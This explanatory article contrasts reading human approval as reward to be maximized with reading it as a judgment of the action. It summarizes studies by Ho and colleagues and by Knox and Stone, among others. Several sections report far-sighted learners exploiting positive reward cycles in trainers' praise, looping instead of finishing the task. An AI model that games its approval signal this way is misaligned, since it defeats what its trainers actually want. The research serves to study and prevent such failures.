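# Human Approval as a Reward to Maximize or a Judgment of the Action

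## Two ways to read an approval signal

An owner is teaching her dog to walk to the house along a garden path and keep out of the flowerbeds. When the dog takes a step along the path, she gives it a biscuit. The biscuit is an example of evaluative feedback, or approval for short, which is a positive or negative signal that a person gives in response to what a learner has just done. Praise, scolding and a button press that sends a robot +1 or −1 are other examples.

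The dog could learn from the biscuit either that steps like this earn biscuits or that this step was correct. For a single step, the difference doesn't matter. Over a whole walk it may, because a dog that is after biscuits has a reason to choose the route with the most biscuits, which may not be the route to the house.

A machine that learns from human feedback faces the same ambiguity, and its designer has to settle it. On the reward reading, approval is a quantity, and the learner should maximize its sum over time. On the verdict reading, approval is evidence about whether the action just taken was right in that situation. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, illustrate the contrast with a two-year-old, Alex, whose parents give him candy for using the toilet. Alex might conclude that using the toilet is a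 good way to get candy, or that it must be correct, since his parents gave him candy for it. Psychology has mostly assumed that he draws the first conclusion. Theories of conditioning describe how animals come to repeat rewarded actions, and on that basis many psychologists have treated teaching as choosing rewards so that a learner who maximizes them will behave as the teacher wants.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

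Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn, by interacting with its environment, to obtain as much reward as possible. Sutton and Barto (2018) lay out the standard model in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. For the dog, the state is the tile of garden it stands on, and the actions are the directions it can walk. If nothing else is good or bad for the dog, the owner's biscuits and scoldings are the rewards. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the target policy is the one the teacher wants the agent to follow.

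The agent's aim in this model is the return, which is the sum of present and future rewards. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor, written γ (gamma) and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less: each further step of delay multiplies a reward's worth by γ. If r₁ is the reward for the present action and r₂, r₃ and so on are the ones that follow, then

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99, so a small increase in γ near 1 greatly extends the agent's horizon. When γ is 0, only r₁ counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic".

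Three further quantities say how good things are for an agent under a given policy:

- Q(s, a), the action value, is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on.
- V(s), the state value, is the return it can expect from state s if it follows its policy from the start. It is the average of the Q values there, weighted by how often the policy picks each action.
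- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage, is how much better the action is than what the agent gets on average from that state.

A made-up example shows how these behave. The dog has reached the front door. It can go in, which earns +1 and ends the lesson. Its only other option is to turn into the flowerbed, which earns a scolding worth −0.5, then step out at the back door for +1, and go in there for another +1. The owner's responses are sensible at every step, because trampling flowers is wrong, while leaving the flowerbed and entering the house are right. The Q of going in at the front is 1 whatever γ is, and the Q of the flowerbed is −0.5 + γ + γ². The last two columns are for a dog that so far picks each option half the time.

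| γ | Q, front door | Q, flowerbed | V | A, front door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 | +0.375 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.21 | 1.105 | −0.105 |

The owner's feedback is the same in every row, but the order flips at a γ of about 0.82. Above that, the two rewards that follow the scolding outweigh it, and the action the owner wants has a negative advantage.

### The two learners, defined

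Ho and colleagues turn each reading into a model of a learner. Their reward-maximizing learner puts the teacher's feedback f in the place of reward. The value of an action is the feedback it draws now plus the best discounted sum of feedback the learner could collect afterwards:

Q(s, a) = f₁ + max over policies of the expected value of (γf₂ + γ²f₃ + …)

In every state, the learner takes the action with the highest Q. The definition doesn't specify how the learner finds Q. It may plan with a map of the garden or work by trial and error, but its goal is the same either way.

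Their action-signaling learner has a different unknown to estimate. It supposes that the teacher has some target policy in mind, considers every policy this could be, and asks how well each one would explain the feedback so far. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, does the rest. With τ for a candidate target policy and h for the history of states, actions and feedback,

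P(τ | h) ∝ P(τ) × ∏ P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, τ)

P(τ) is the prior, the probability the learner gives to a candidate policy τ before any feedback. The product runs over every response so far, and each factor is the probability that the teacher would give that response to that action if she were teaching τ. For each action available in the current state, the learner then adds up the probabilities of all the candidate policies that prescribe it, and takes the action with the largest total.

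Something has to connect correctness with biscuits, and that is the likelihood term. In the version that Ho and colleagues programmed, feedback runs from −1 to +1, and its likelihood follows an S-shaped curve:

P(f | action correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−kf))

P(f | action incorrect) = 1/(1 + e^(kf))

The constant k sets how reliable the learner assumes the teacher to be. A response of zero is equally likely either way, so this learner learns nothing from a teacher's silence. Ho and colleagues found similar results with other curves in simulations and pilot studies, and they do not consider the exact shape important.

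At the front door, with k at 2 and both actions initially equally likely, one +1 for going in raises the probability that going in is right from 50% to 88%. One scolding for the flowerbed then raises it to 95%, since evidence against one of two options is evidence for the other. The praise at the back door does not affect this probability, because it was about what to do in the flowerbed and at the back door. This learner goes in at the front door whatever the value of γ, because its definition does not include γ.

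Both learners add up feedback. With a flat prior, the action-signaling learner prefers, in each state, the action with the largest total feedback so far. That total combines responses to the same action in the same state, which serve as evidence about whether the action is right. The reward-maximizing learner instead adds up responses to different actions along a route, counting them as reward earned.

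### When the readings agree and when they can part

If the lesson involves only a single choice, such as pressing a particular lever once, no observer could tell the two learners apart, because the reward-maximizing learner has no later feedback to pursue.

They also agree when γ is 0, however long the task. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper by the same group, states this condition explicitly. Its verdict learner, which is simpler than the Bayesian one, scores an action's correctness by the feedback the action receives. A reward-maximizing learner that ignores the future values the action by that same feedback, so the two learn the same policy. Their policies can diverge only if the reward-maximizing learner gives enough weight to future feedback. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement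 Learners* (2020) describes two kinds of action-signaling learner. One keeps a probability for each action being the best in its state. The other stores only the average feedback for each pair of state and action, which is also what a reward-maximizing learner with a γ of 0 tries to estimate.

The Bayesian learner matches a myopic reward-maximizer a little less closely. Suppose a teacher praises one action mildly, at 0.5, three times and another action strongly, at 1, once. The myopic reward-maximizer prefers the strongly praised action, but the Bayesian learner, with a flat prior, prefers the one praised three times. When γ is 0, the two are sure to agree if the teacher praises the right action and scolds the others, but they can disagree if the feedback is less consistent.

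Sutton and Barto remark that if an agent's actions affect only the immediate reward and not later ones, a myopic agent maximizes the full return by maximizing each reward separately. The two readings then also agree, at any γ, given the same orderly teacher.

So the two learners can behave differently under this kind of teacher only if the task has several steps, the actions influence which feedback comes later, and the learner values that later feedback. Even then, whether they do depends on the pattern of feedback. In the garden, the trouble came from praise for intermediate steps. If the detour had led back to the front door instead of ending at the back, the dog could have gone round it again and again, in what is called a positive reward cycle.

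Other feedback works for a reward-maximizing learner but not for an action-signaling one, which reads each signal as a judgment of the action. Ho and colleagues consider an owner who gives nothing for steps along the path, rewards the dog only when it enters the house, and punishes it for entering the garden. A reward-maximizing learner with a γ of 0.9 can work out the whole route from this, because the value of arriving spreads back to the steps that lead there. An action-signaling learner gets too little information, because most of the steps it needs to learn about get no feedback. Sutton and Barto describe a common way to train a robot to escape a maze, which is to give it a reward of −1 for every step until it is out. A reward-maximizing learner learns to get out quickly, but an action-signaling learner would take every step to be wrong, including the correct ones.

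Their advice to designers fits the reward reading but would be poor advice under the verdict reading. They write that the reward signal should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". For example, a chess program should earn reward for winning and not for taking pieces, or it may find a way to take pieces and still lose the game. Under the verdict reading, however, the owner uses her biscuits to tell the dog how it should get to the house.

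Ho and colleagues don't treat the two readings as exhaustive or strictly exclusive, and people may mix them. The judgment a signal conveys also seems to depend partly on its value as a reward. If biscuits and shocks were arbitrary signs, a teacher could just as easily use the shock to mean "correct", and hardly anyone would expect that to work.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Arguments about whether approval "is" reward often mix up three independent questions: what the signal is evidence of, how far ahead the learner optimizes, and who works out which actions led to which results.

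Researchers have interpreted human feedback in more than two ways. *APPLE* (2021), a paper on robot navigation, lists three ways of fitting it into reinforcement learning. Some researchers use it directly as reward. TAMER, a framework for training agents by human feedback, can be understood as treating it as a value, meaning the payoff to expect from the present behavior if the agent goes on to act as the human wishes. COACH, a later method, treats it as an advantage, a judgment of how much better or worse the behavior is than what the human currently expects of the agent. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) adds policy shaping, in which the feedback labels the action as optimal or not. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) lists interpreting the feedback correctly among the main challenges of the approach, because the interpretation determines how the feedback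 changes the policy. The field has not converged on one interpretation since. A survey by Bahrpeyma (2026), *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, still describes TAMER as a model of human reinforcement, policy shaping as policy labels, and COACH as policy-dependent advantage.

The discount factor γ determines how far ahead the learner optimizes, and the designer usually sets it without the trainer knowing. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) distinguishes the task objective, which is what the human trainer wants, from the learning objective, which is what the algorithm maximizes. An agent can do very well on its learning objective and badly on the task. The paper also describes how γ affects what the trainer can express. When γ is 1, the trainer can use feedback to convey a goal, for instance by giving 0 for reaching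 it and −1 for every other step. The agent may then find a better route than the trainer knows, or a new one if the old one is blocked. When γ is 0, the trainer can convey a policy but no wider goal, and has to micromanage the agent.

That burden is part of credit assignment, the work of figuring out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later result. A chess program that receives only "won" or "lost" has to work out which of its forty moves mattered. A coach who comments on each move has already done that work, so the program only has to learn her judgments, though it will learn her mistakes too. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* points out that human evaluative feedback takes an action's long-term consequences into account through the teacher's knowledge of the task, so the feedback can be far-sighted even when the learner isn't.

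A smaller credit assignment problem remains in any case, because people take time to react. In the grid-world task that Knox and Stone used, a step lasted about 800 milliseconds, so a button press might be a response to the current action or an earlier one. TAMER spreads each signal over several recent actions in proportion to how likely each one is to have prompted it. This kind of credit assignment estimates which action the person was responding to, rather than what an action led to.

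The word "reward" is a poor guide to how an agent uses an approval signal. Knox and Stone call the signal in TAMER "human reward". TAMER fits a model to that signal, predicts the human reward for each available action, and takes the action with the highest prediction. Its discount factor γ is 0, so the reward function and the value function are the same, and learning reduces to supervised learning, which means fitting a model to examples with known answers. TAMER therefore behaves much like an agent that treats approval as a judgment of the action, even though it calls the signal a reward.

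Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) deliberately make a similar separation in *MONA*, a training method from Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its immediate reward plus the expected value of everything after it. MONA drops the second term and adds to the immediate reward an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent optimizes only this immediate reward, while the overseer, a person or a system, considers the long term. Farquhar and colleagues note that the approval is still mathematically "a kind of reward". Foresight in an agent's behavior can therefore come from its own optimization or from the approval it receives, and a designer can choose how much to take from each.

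## What happens when praise is added up and maximized

An agent that treats approval as reward and plans far ahead will act to get the most total approval. If the approval is ordinary praise given during a lesson, the agent may prolong the lesson indefinitely to get more praise.

Two tiles of the garden show why. Tile B is next to the house, and tile A is one step further away. From B, the dog can enter the house, which earns +1 and ends the lesson, or step back to A, which earns a mild scolding of −0.25. When it returns from A to B, the owner is pleased to see it heading the right way again and gives it +0.5.

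Each response makes sense on its own, but a trip to A and back earns a net +0.25, and the dog can repeat it for as long as it likes. This makes the trip a positive reward cycle. Each lap takes two steps, so it counts γ² times as much as the lap before, and looping forever from B is worth

(−0.25 + 0.5γ)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (−0.25 + 0.5γ)/(1 − γ²)

| γ | Entering the house from B | Looping forever from B |
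|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.05 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 2.31 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 1 | unlimited |

Looping is worth more than entering once γ passes about 0.90. The dog then never goes in, because each time it is back at B it faces the same choice as before, so if one lap was worth making, the next one is too. To make the dog enter, the reward at the door must be more than 2.31 when γ is 0.95, and more than 12.3 when γ is 0.99. When γ is 1, no finite reward is enough. A dog with a γ of 0 compares +1 with −0.25 and goes straight in.

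### When added rewards do no harm

Designers of reinforcement learning systems ran into such loops before anyone connected them with human praise. If the only reward in a task comes at the end, a learner may take a long time to stumble on it, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress, which they call shaping. The learner may then pursue the added rewards and neglect the task.

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of added reward that avoids this. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, restates their theorem. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which works like the height of a point on a hill. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

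F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, under standard conditions, any policy that is optimal with these rewards added is also optimal without them.

The reason is easiest to see when γ is 1. The learner then earns the height it gains on each step and pays for the height it loses, so a loop that ends where it started earns nothing. For other values of γ, the added rewards along a route of n steps cancel in the same way, except at the two ends:

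F₁ + γF₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Fₙ = γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the final state has a potential of 0, or if the task runs forever with γ below 1 so that γⁿ approaches 0, the total is −Φ(first state) whatever route the learner takes. Every policy's return from a given state then shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

Wiewiora also proved that a learner given these rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no added rewards but starts with its Q values raised by the potential of each state. Given the same experience, the two choose their next actions with the same probabilities under almost all common rules for choosing actions. These rewards therefore act like a first guess about which states are good. They can speed up learning, or slow it down if the guess is poor, but they don't change which behavior is best.

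The owner's praise does not have this form. She gives 0.5 for the step from A to B and takes away only 0.25 for the reverse step. When γ is 1, no heights fit these rewards, because the climb and the descent between two points must cancel. When γ is 0.95, heights of −2.69 for A and −2.31 for B fit both steps. But with the house at 0, the formula then requires an added reward of 2.31 for going in, on top of any reward for finishing itself, and the owner gives only 1 in total. Her feedback is therefore equivalent to a task in which moving between the tiles earns nothing and entering the house earns −1.31, so a learner maximizes its return in that task by staying outside.

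*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* distinguishes between giving a state's evaluation as reward at every step and rewarding only improvements in that evaluation. An owner who praises the dog whenever it is near the house is doing the first. If she instead praises it only for getting nearer, she still has to penalize it for moving away, by about as much as she rewarded it for approaching, to satisfy the theorem. Feedback equal to each action's advantage under the best policy would be safe, since no action could then score above zero, but people who train agents usually give some positive feedback.

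### Trainers praise more than they scold

In 2012, Knox and Stone argued in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that positive reward cycles are likely whenever people do the rewarding, because people give so much more praise than punishment. They reexamined two earlier experiments in which 27 people had taught agents to play Tetris and 19 had taught a simulated car to climb a hill. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Good performance doesn't explain this, because eight of the Tetris trainers had agents that could not clear even ten lines in a game, and all eight still gave more praise than punishment. Knox and Stone also cite an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, in which 16 of 18 people gave mostly positive rewards during the first quarter of training, when the agents were generally at their worst.

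If most feedback is positive, some loop of actions will probably bring a net gain. To find out what a far-sighted learner would do with such feedback, Knox and Stone reused data from the mountain car task, in which a car has to accelerate back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. TAMER had learned a model of each of the 19 trainers' feedback. Knox and Stone froze these models and trained new learners with the models' predictions as reward, repeating this for 15 values of γ from 0 to 1. Each learner made 4,000 attempts, and an attempt ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top.

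When γ was 1, the car never reached the top in any of the last 500 attempts with any of the 19 models. When γ was 0.99, the same thing happened with 18 of the 19. Yet with all 19 models, the learner collected more predicted human reward per attempt at a γ of 1 than at a γ of 0.

The learning curves suggest that poor learning did not cause the failure. At a γ of 1, the learners performed well for a while, then their performance quickly fell to the lowest level, as if they had just discovered something more rewarding than the hilltop. Knox and Stone watched five of them, and each kept cycling through roughly the same states until time ran out. The results are most secure at the two extremes of γ. Knox and Stone note that for values in between, a different learning algorithm might have found policies that received more reward.

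### Trainers who face the learner they are training

One objection to the mountain-car result is that the 19 trainers had taught myopic agents. A person who teaches such an agent soon learns to praise each good step. With a far-sighted agent, the same person might withhold praise until the car reached the top.

Knox and Stone raised this objection and answered it with a second study in the same paper, in which the agent used the same γ during training by a person as in the evaluation. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and asked them to teach a simulated robot to find water as fast as possible in a grid of 30 cells. The shortest route took 19 steps. One key sent +1 and another −1, and the trainers decided how to use them. Each robot had a γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, with 7 to 10 trainers for each value. A session ended after the robot had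 reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

The robot planned with a map of the grid and recalculated the value of every cell about 40 times per step. Its behavior was therefore close to the best possible for its current model of the trainer's feedback, so Knox and Stone could attribute differences between the groups to what the robot was maximizing.

Performance fell steadily as γ rose. Robots with a γ of 0 were significantly more likely to reach the water all five times than robots with a γ of 0.9 (p = 0.03) or 1 (p = 0.0006). The difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. The groups were too small to show that a completely myopic learner does better than one that looks a few steps ahead, but the results are good evidence against a long horizon.

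The trainers adapted to γ, but not enough. At a γ of 0, every trainer gave more praise than punishment, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave more punishment than praise. One trainer with a robot at 0.9 reported that the reward key had little effect and that only the punishment key worked. In each group, the robots that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than any of the robots that did. The ratio separating the two shifted towards more punishment as γ rose, so trainers of robots with a high γ succeeded only if they gave little praise relative to punishment.

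Because the grid was small, Knox and Stone could search each trainer's feedback for cycles directly. They found at least one positive cycle in the feedback of 35 of the 42 trainers, so a robot that maximized that feedback with a γ of 1 would have stayed away from the water. Even among the trainers who mostly punished, half had created a positive cycle.

A trainer could get rid of positive cycles by giving only negative feedback, so that every extra step lowers the total reward. Knox and Stone reject this as a general solution because it works only if every way of ending the task is good. If leaving the garden through a gate onto the road also ends the lesson, a dog scolded at every step will take whichever exit is closer.

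Knox and Stone do not conclude that a γ of 0 is always best. But they write that if further work established this, researchers might have to stop using the phrase "human reward", since it would invite confusion with the reinforcement learning sense of "reward".

### A chat room and an artificial arm

Earlier projects had mostly avoided the problem by using short horizons, though nobody had pointed this out before Knox and Stone. When programmers write the reward function, they rarely set γ below 0.9. Knox and Stone checked six earlier projects that learned from people's rewards and punishments, asking some of the researchers for values missing from their papers. Five projects had used a γ between 0.7 and 0.9, and the sixth had used 0.99 but with very short time steps.

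Cobot, a software agent by Isbell and colleagues, had a γ of 0.7. It took part in conversations in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world. Every few minutes it chose an action, such as raising a topic, introducing two users to each other or staying silent, and anyone present could reward or punish it with a typed command. Hugs and spankings also counted, but for less. Cobot learned the tastes of its most dedicated trainers. One user liked a word game called a roll call, and Cobot came to choose it almost every time it acted on what it had learned from her.

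Yet Cobot's average reward fell over the months of the experiment. Boredom may partly explain this, but users who were getting what they wanted also stopped rewarding it. This complicates the view of approval as a reward to maximize, because praise declined while Cobot was learning to do what its most active trainers liked.

In 2011, Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues used approval, with a γ of 0.99, to train the controller of a simulated prosthetic arm (*Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*). A myoelectric prosthesis moves in response to electrical signals from the wearer's muscles, and somebody normally has to calibrate it by hand. Pilarski and colleagues recorded muscle signals from an able-bodied person who repeatedly reached out, relaxed and pulled back an arm. They then let a learning algorithm set the speed of the simulated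 elbow and wrist. A human trainer saw the target position overlaid on the actual one and pressed keys to give a reward of +0.5 or −0.5. Without a key press, the reward was 0, apart from a quickly fading remainder of the previous reward.

The controller trained on each joint separately, then on both together. After less than ten minutes with the trainer, it kept the joints on target most of the time, both on the recording used in training and on one from a different day. Where the arm still settled consistently too high or too low, it was largely because the trainer had rewarded that position.

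A step in this system lasted only 5 milliseconds, so even with a γ of 0.99, a reward one second ahead was 200 steps away and counted for 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of its full value. In the grid world, where a step took 0.8 seconds, the same γ would leave it with almost 99%. The arm is good evidence that a machine can learn a useful skill by adding up human approval over a fraction of a second, but it isn't evidence of what happens over a minute.

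Pilarski and colleagues also describe a problem that arises when trainers stop giving feedback. Their algorithm explores more when rewards differ from its predictions. This helps if the user's wishes have changed, but inconsistent feedback over a long period can spoil a good controller. The behavior of Cobot's users suggests that people may well stop praising a machine once it does what they want. A designer could freeze the controller after training, but then it would no longer adapt to the wearer.

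### The case for maximizing

Despite these difficulties, a far-sighted learner is useful because a trainer can give it a goal instead of approving every step. The learner may then cope with a blocked path or places the trainer never covered, and perhaps find a better route than the trainer knows.

To get these benefits from real trainers, Knox and Stone had to deal with the positive cycles. Their solution, first reported in 2013 in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, was to make the task never-ending. In the studies described so far, rewards stopped counting once the robot reached the water, so by arriving it gave up all future praise. In the new version, the robot went back to the start after reaching the water, and all later rewards still counted towards its return.

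Making the task never-ending stops a trainer's general generosity from affecting which policy is best. If the trainer adds a positive constant c to every reward, the return of every policy in a never-ending task rises by c/(1 − γ), so their ranking stays the same. In a task that ends after n steps, the return rises by c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which increases with n, so the added constant rewards the learner for taking longer.

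On the two tiles, suppose the dog finds itself back on A after entering the house. Going in earns +1 and stepping back earns −0.25, and both lead to A, so going in is better at any γ. The never-ending version removes the advantage of delay itself, but a loop can still be the better choice if its praise is richer than that on the route through the goal. For example, if the lesson restarted twelve steps from B and the owner gave nothing for the first eleven of them, then at a γ of 0.99 the dog would again do better by going back and forth between A and B.

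This worked in the grid world, where robots now succeeded at similar rates for every γ below 1, and the group at 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. Each group had between 20 and 23 trainers. According to Knox and Stone, this was the first time an agent had learned successfully from human reward with such a long horizon. The robots used the same algorithm as in the earlier grid study, which Knox and Stone call VI-TAMER. It models the trainer's feedback with TAMER and uses value iteration, a standard planning method, to find the actions that lead to the most predicted feedback in the long run. More praise also no longer went with failure, and in the groups with a γ of 0.9 or less, the robots that did better had received a higher share of praise.

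The far-sighted and myopic robots had similar success rates, so it was unclear whether the far-sighted ones had learned anything more. Knox and Stone ran two tests on the robots that had learned to reach the water reliably. In one, they started each robot from each of ten cells that were off the best route, including some it might never have visited. Of the 19 robots with a γ of 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten cells. Robots with a lower γ did so less often, although they may also have had less experience of those cells during training.

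In the other test, Knox and Stone blocked the best route two cells before the water. Nine of the 19 robots with a γ of 0.99 found another way within 100 steps. Only one of 14 did so at 0.9, one of 12 at 1, and none at 0 or 0.7. The trainers had never given feedback about a blocked route, so the robots that got through must have learned both which steps to take and something about where the water was. Even at 0.99, though, more than half the robots failed. Neither test showed a robot finding a better route than its trainer knew, which Knox and Stone mention only as a possibility.

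### When the learner can't plan over everything

VI-TAMER can recalculate the value of every state many times per step because there are only 30 states. This is infeasible in larger tasks, so most practical algorithms concentrate on states that the learner can reach soon. To test the effect of this local bias, Knox and Stone used a version of their algorithm that plans by simulating 40-step routes from the robot's current cell. They kept γ at 0.99 and the task never-ending.

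The trouble with praise came back, and the median robot now needed 250 steps to reach the water for the first time, compared with 70 for VI-TAMER. Knox and Stone suspect this is because every cell starts with a value of zero. Since most feedback is positive, the cells that the robot visits or considers while planning soon have higher values than the ones it has never considered, so it stays near where it started. The trainer then has no chance to praise it for the steps that lead to the water. Maps of the robots' learned values fit this explanation, since distant cells are often still at zero.

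One remedy would be to start with high values for unvisited cells, so that the robot explores them. But a robot that explores thoroughly will spend much of its time doing what its trainer has just punished, and the trainer may conclude that it isn't learning. Knox and Stone suggest that mildly optimistic starting values, or values equal to the average reward, might help, but they did not test this.

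They also ran the mountain car's 19 feedback models in a never-ending version of the task, using a learning algorithm with the same local bias. At a γ of 0.99, the car reached the top about 150 steps sooner on average than in the version that ends when it gets there. Performance was still much worse than at lower values of γ, and it was especially poor above 0.9. A γ of 0.7 gave the best average, but its lead over a γ of 0 was small and not statistically significant.

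A last experiment added a pit to the grid, closer to the start than the water. Falling in also ended the attempt, so a trainer could no longer succeed by punishing everything. VI-TAMER again did best in the never-ending task. But in the version that ended at the water or the pit, robots with the weaker, locally biased planner were more likely to reach the water ten times than robots with the stronger one. Knox and Stone think the weaker planner was less able to find the positive cycles in its trainer's feedback. They write that "failing to achieve an undesirable objective can be better than achieving it." The groups had only 14 and 16 trainers, and the other two measures of success did not show a significant difference. Still, the explanation fits the mountain-car learners, which did well until they learned to collect more reward.

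Knox and Stone recommend that an agent that may have to learn to reach a goal from human reward either be myopic or experience its task as never-ending. For practical use they prefer the myopic option, because most realistic tasks are too large to plan over completely. But they expect the greatest future gains to come from far-sighted learners, if someone can find an algorithm that works in a complex task despite people's generosity with reward.

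## What people mean by praise and punishment

Knox and Stone looked for an algorithm that could handle people's generosity with praise. Other researchers have asked what people mean when they praise or punish a learner. An algorithm that misinterprets its trainer's feedback may go wrong however well it optimizes, as happened with the mountain car.

### Praise for actions the learner hasn't taken yet

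Designers of several early robots and software agents gave a person control of the reward signal. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, examined the assumption behind this, that a person's rewards are compatible with the kind a reinforcement learning algorithm expects. They used a video game in which a virtual robot called Sophie learns to bake a cake. Sophie can turn, pick things up, put them down and use them. The player can't tell Sophie what to do, only send rewards between −1 and +1 with the mouse. Eighteen people played the game in the lab. According to a short account of the project, MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, all but one taught Sophie the task.

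Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates action values by trial and error and credits each reward to the action just taken. The game also let players attach a reward to an object, and many of these object rewards had little to do with the object Sophie had last handled. In the clearest cases, Sophie faced a shelf holding an empty bowl and an empty tray. Sophie had done nothing with either that deserved praise, but 15 of the 18 players rewarded the bowl or the tray, apparently to get Sophie to pick it up next.

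This use of praise fits neither the reward reading nor the verdict reading. Suppose Sophie has just turned towards the shelf when the player rewards the bowl. The player means to guide her next action, but Q-learning raises the value of turning, and an action-signaling learner treats turning as correct. TAMER's method of spreading a signal over recent actions wouldn't help, since it applies the signal only to actions already taken.

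Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in a second paper with the same main title, gave this kind of message a channel of its own. Players could now right-click on an object to draw a yellow square around it, which meant "Pay attention to this!" Sophie waited 1.5 seconds before each action. If a guidance message arrived in that time, Sophie chose at random among the actions involving that object. Otherwise it chose according to its learned values, as before. The left button still gave ordinary feedback. Ordinary players who had the guidance channel taught Sophie much faster than players who had only feedback:

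| Average per player | Feedback only | Feedback and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed to learn the task | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions needed to learn the task | 816 | 368 |
| Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 |

A guidance message narrows Sophie's choice of next action, so it would speed up learning even if nobody had misused the reward channel. The experiment shows that people can give useful guidance about future actions, but it doesn't show how much harm they did by giving that guidance through the reward signal.

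The players also changed their teaching as they learned how Sophie worked. Many tried object rewards early on but gave them up, telling the researchers these did not seem to be working. They were right, because the algorithm treated an object reward like any other. Players also gave more rewards per action as training went on, whereas Cobot's users had gradually stopped giving them. Several said they had realized their feedback was helping. In a later version, Sophie looked at each object it was considering before it acted, so a long series of glances meant it was undecided. The share of guidance players gave while Sophie had at least three equally good options then rose from 36% to 48%.

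Some of the praise was probably encouragement. The 18 people whose early generosity Knox and Stone cited gave positive rewards about 70% of the time, on average, over the whole of training. A few said in interviews that they thought positive feedback would be better for learning. MacQuarrie (2012), summarizing Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 paper combining these studies, reports that praise and punishment became more even once players could direct a reward at the robot itself. One would expect this if some of the earlier praise had been meant to encourage Sophie. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) hypothesize that cute robots worsen people's bias towards positive feedback.

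### A test that separates the two readings

The kitchen studies show that people use the reward signal for several purposes, but were not designed to test whether people expect a learner to add up their praise. Ho, Cushman, Littman and Austerweil designed their 2019 experiments to test this, using a small version of the garden.

The garden is a square of nine tiles. The dog starts at the bottom left, and the house is at the top right. The four tiles at the bottom right are flowerbed, and the rest form a path up the left side and along the top. The dog should go up twice and then right twice. The first three steps are intermediate, and the fourth takes the dog into the house and ends the lesson.

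Ho and colleagues looked for positive reward cycles in people's feedback, meaning loops of actions that earn the learner a net reward each time around. A teacher who thinks the dog wants biscuits has to prevent such loops, either by praising the intermediate steps less or by punishing steps in the wrong direction more. A teacher who thinks the dog is trying to find out what is right can praise every correct step without worrying about loops. If people create positive cycles and leave them in place, they probably don't assume that the learner is maximizing reward.

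Finding no cycles would not have shown that people teach by incentives, because feedback without cycles could suit either kind of learner.

The argument also has a gap, because a teacher might treat biscuits as rewards but assume that the dog thinks only about the next one. Loops would then do no harm. To find out whether people saw the dog this way, Ho and colleagues asked them which sequences of feedback a dog would prefer to getting nothing. In the first experiment, 35 of 39 people thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises, so most believed that later praise could make up for earlier scolding. But they could believe this without believing that a dog would plan a walk through the flowerbed to get the praise.

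### One judgment at a time

In Experiment 1a, participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk met a "school" of 24 dogs of different colors. Each dog made one move, and together they covered every possible move on the nine tiles. After each move, the participant responded using a slider that ran from a mild shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. Ho and colleagues coded these responses from −1 to +1.

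They then checked whether participants had created cycles knowingly. A short loop, in which the dog steps back and forth between two path tiles, counted as knowing if the participant had rewarded both steps. A longer loop through the flowerbed counted only if the participant's answers about dogs' preferences implied that a dog would like that mixture of scolding and praise. This method needs no assumption about γ or about how many scoldings equal one shock. By this standard, 36 of the 39 participants knowingly created at least one positive cycle.

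The largest loop has six steps. The dog takes three correct steps along the path, turns down into the flowerbed, crosses to a second flowerbed tile, and steps out at the start. A teacher who judged each step separately would praise four steps and scold two. On average, participants gave the loop a net reward of +1.20, more than the treats at the top of the scale are worth. Ho and colleagues calculated how a reward-maximizing learner with a γ of 0.99 would respond to each participant's feedback. For 38 of the 39 participants, the learner ended up going in circles.

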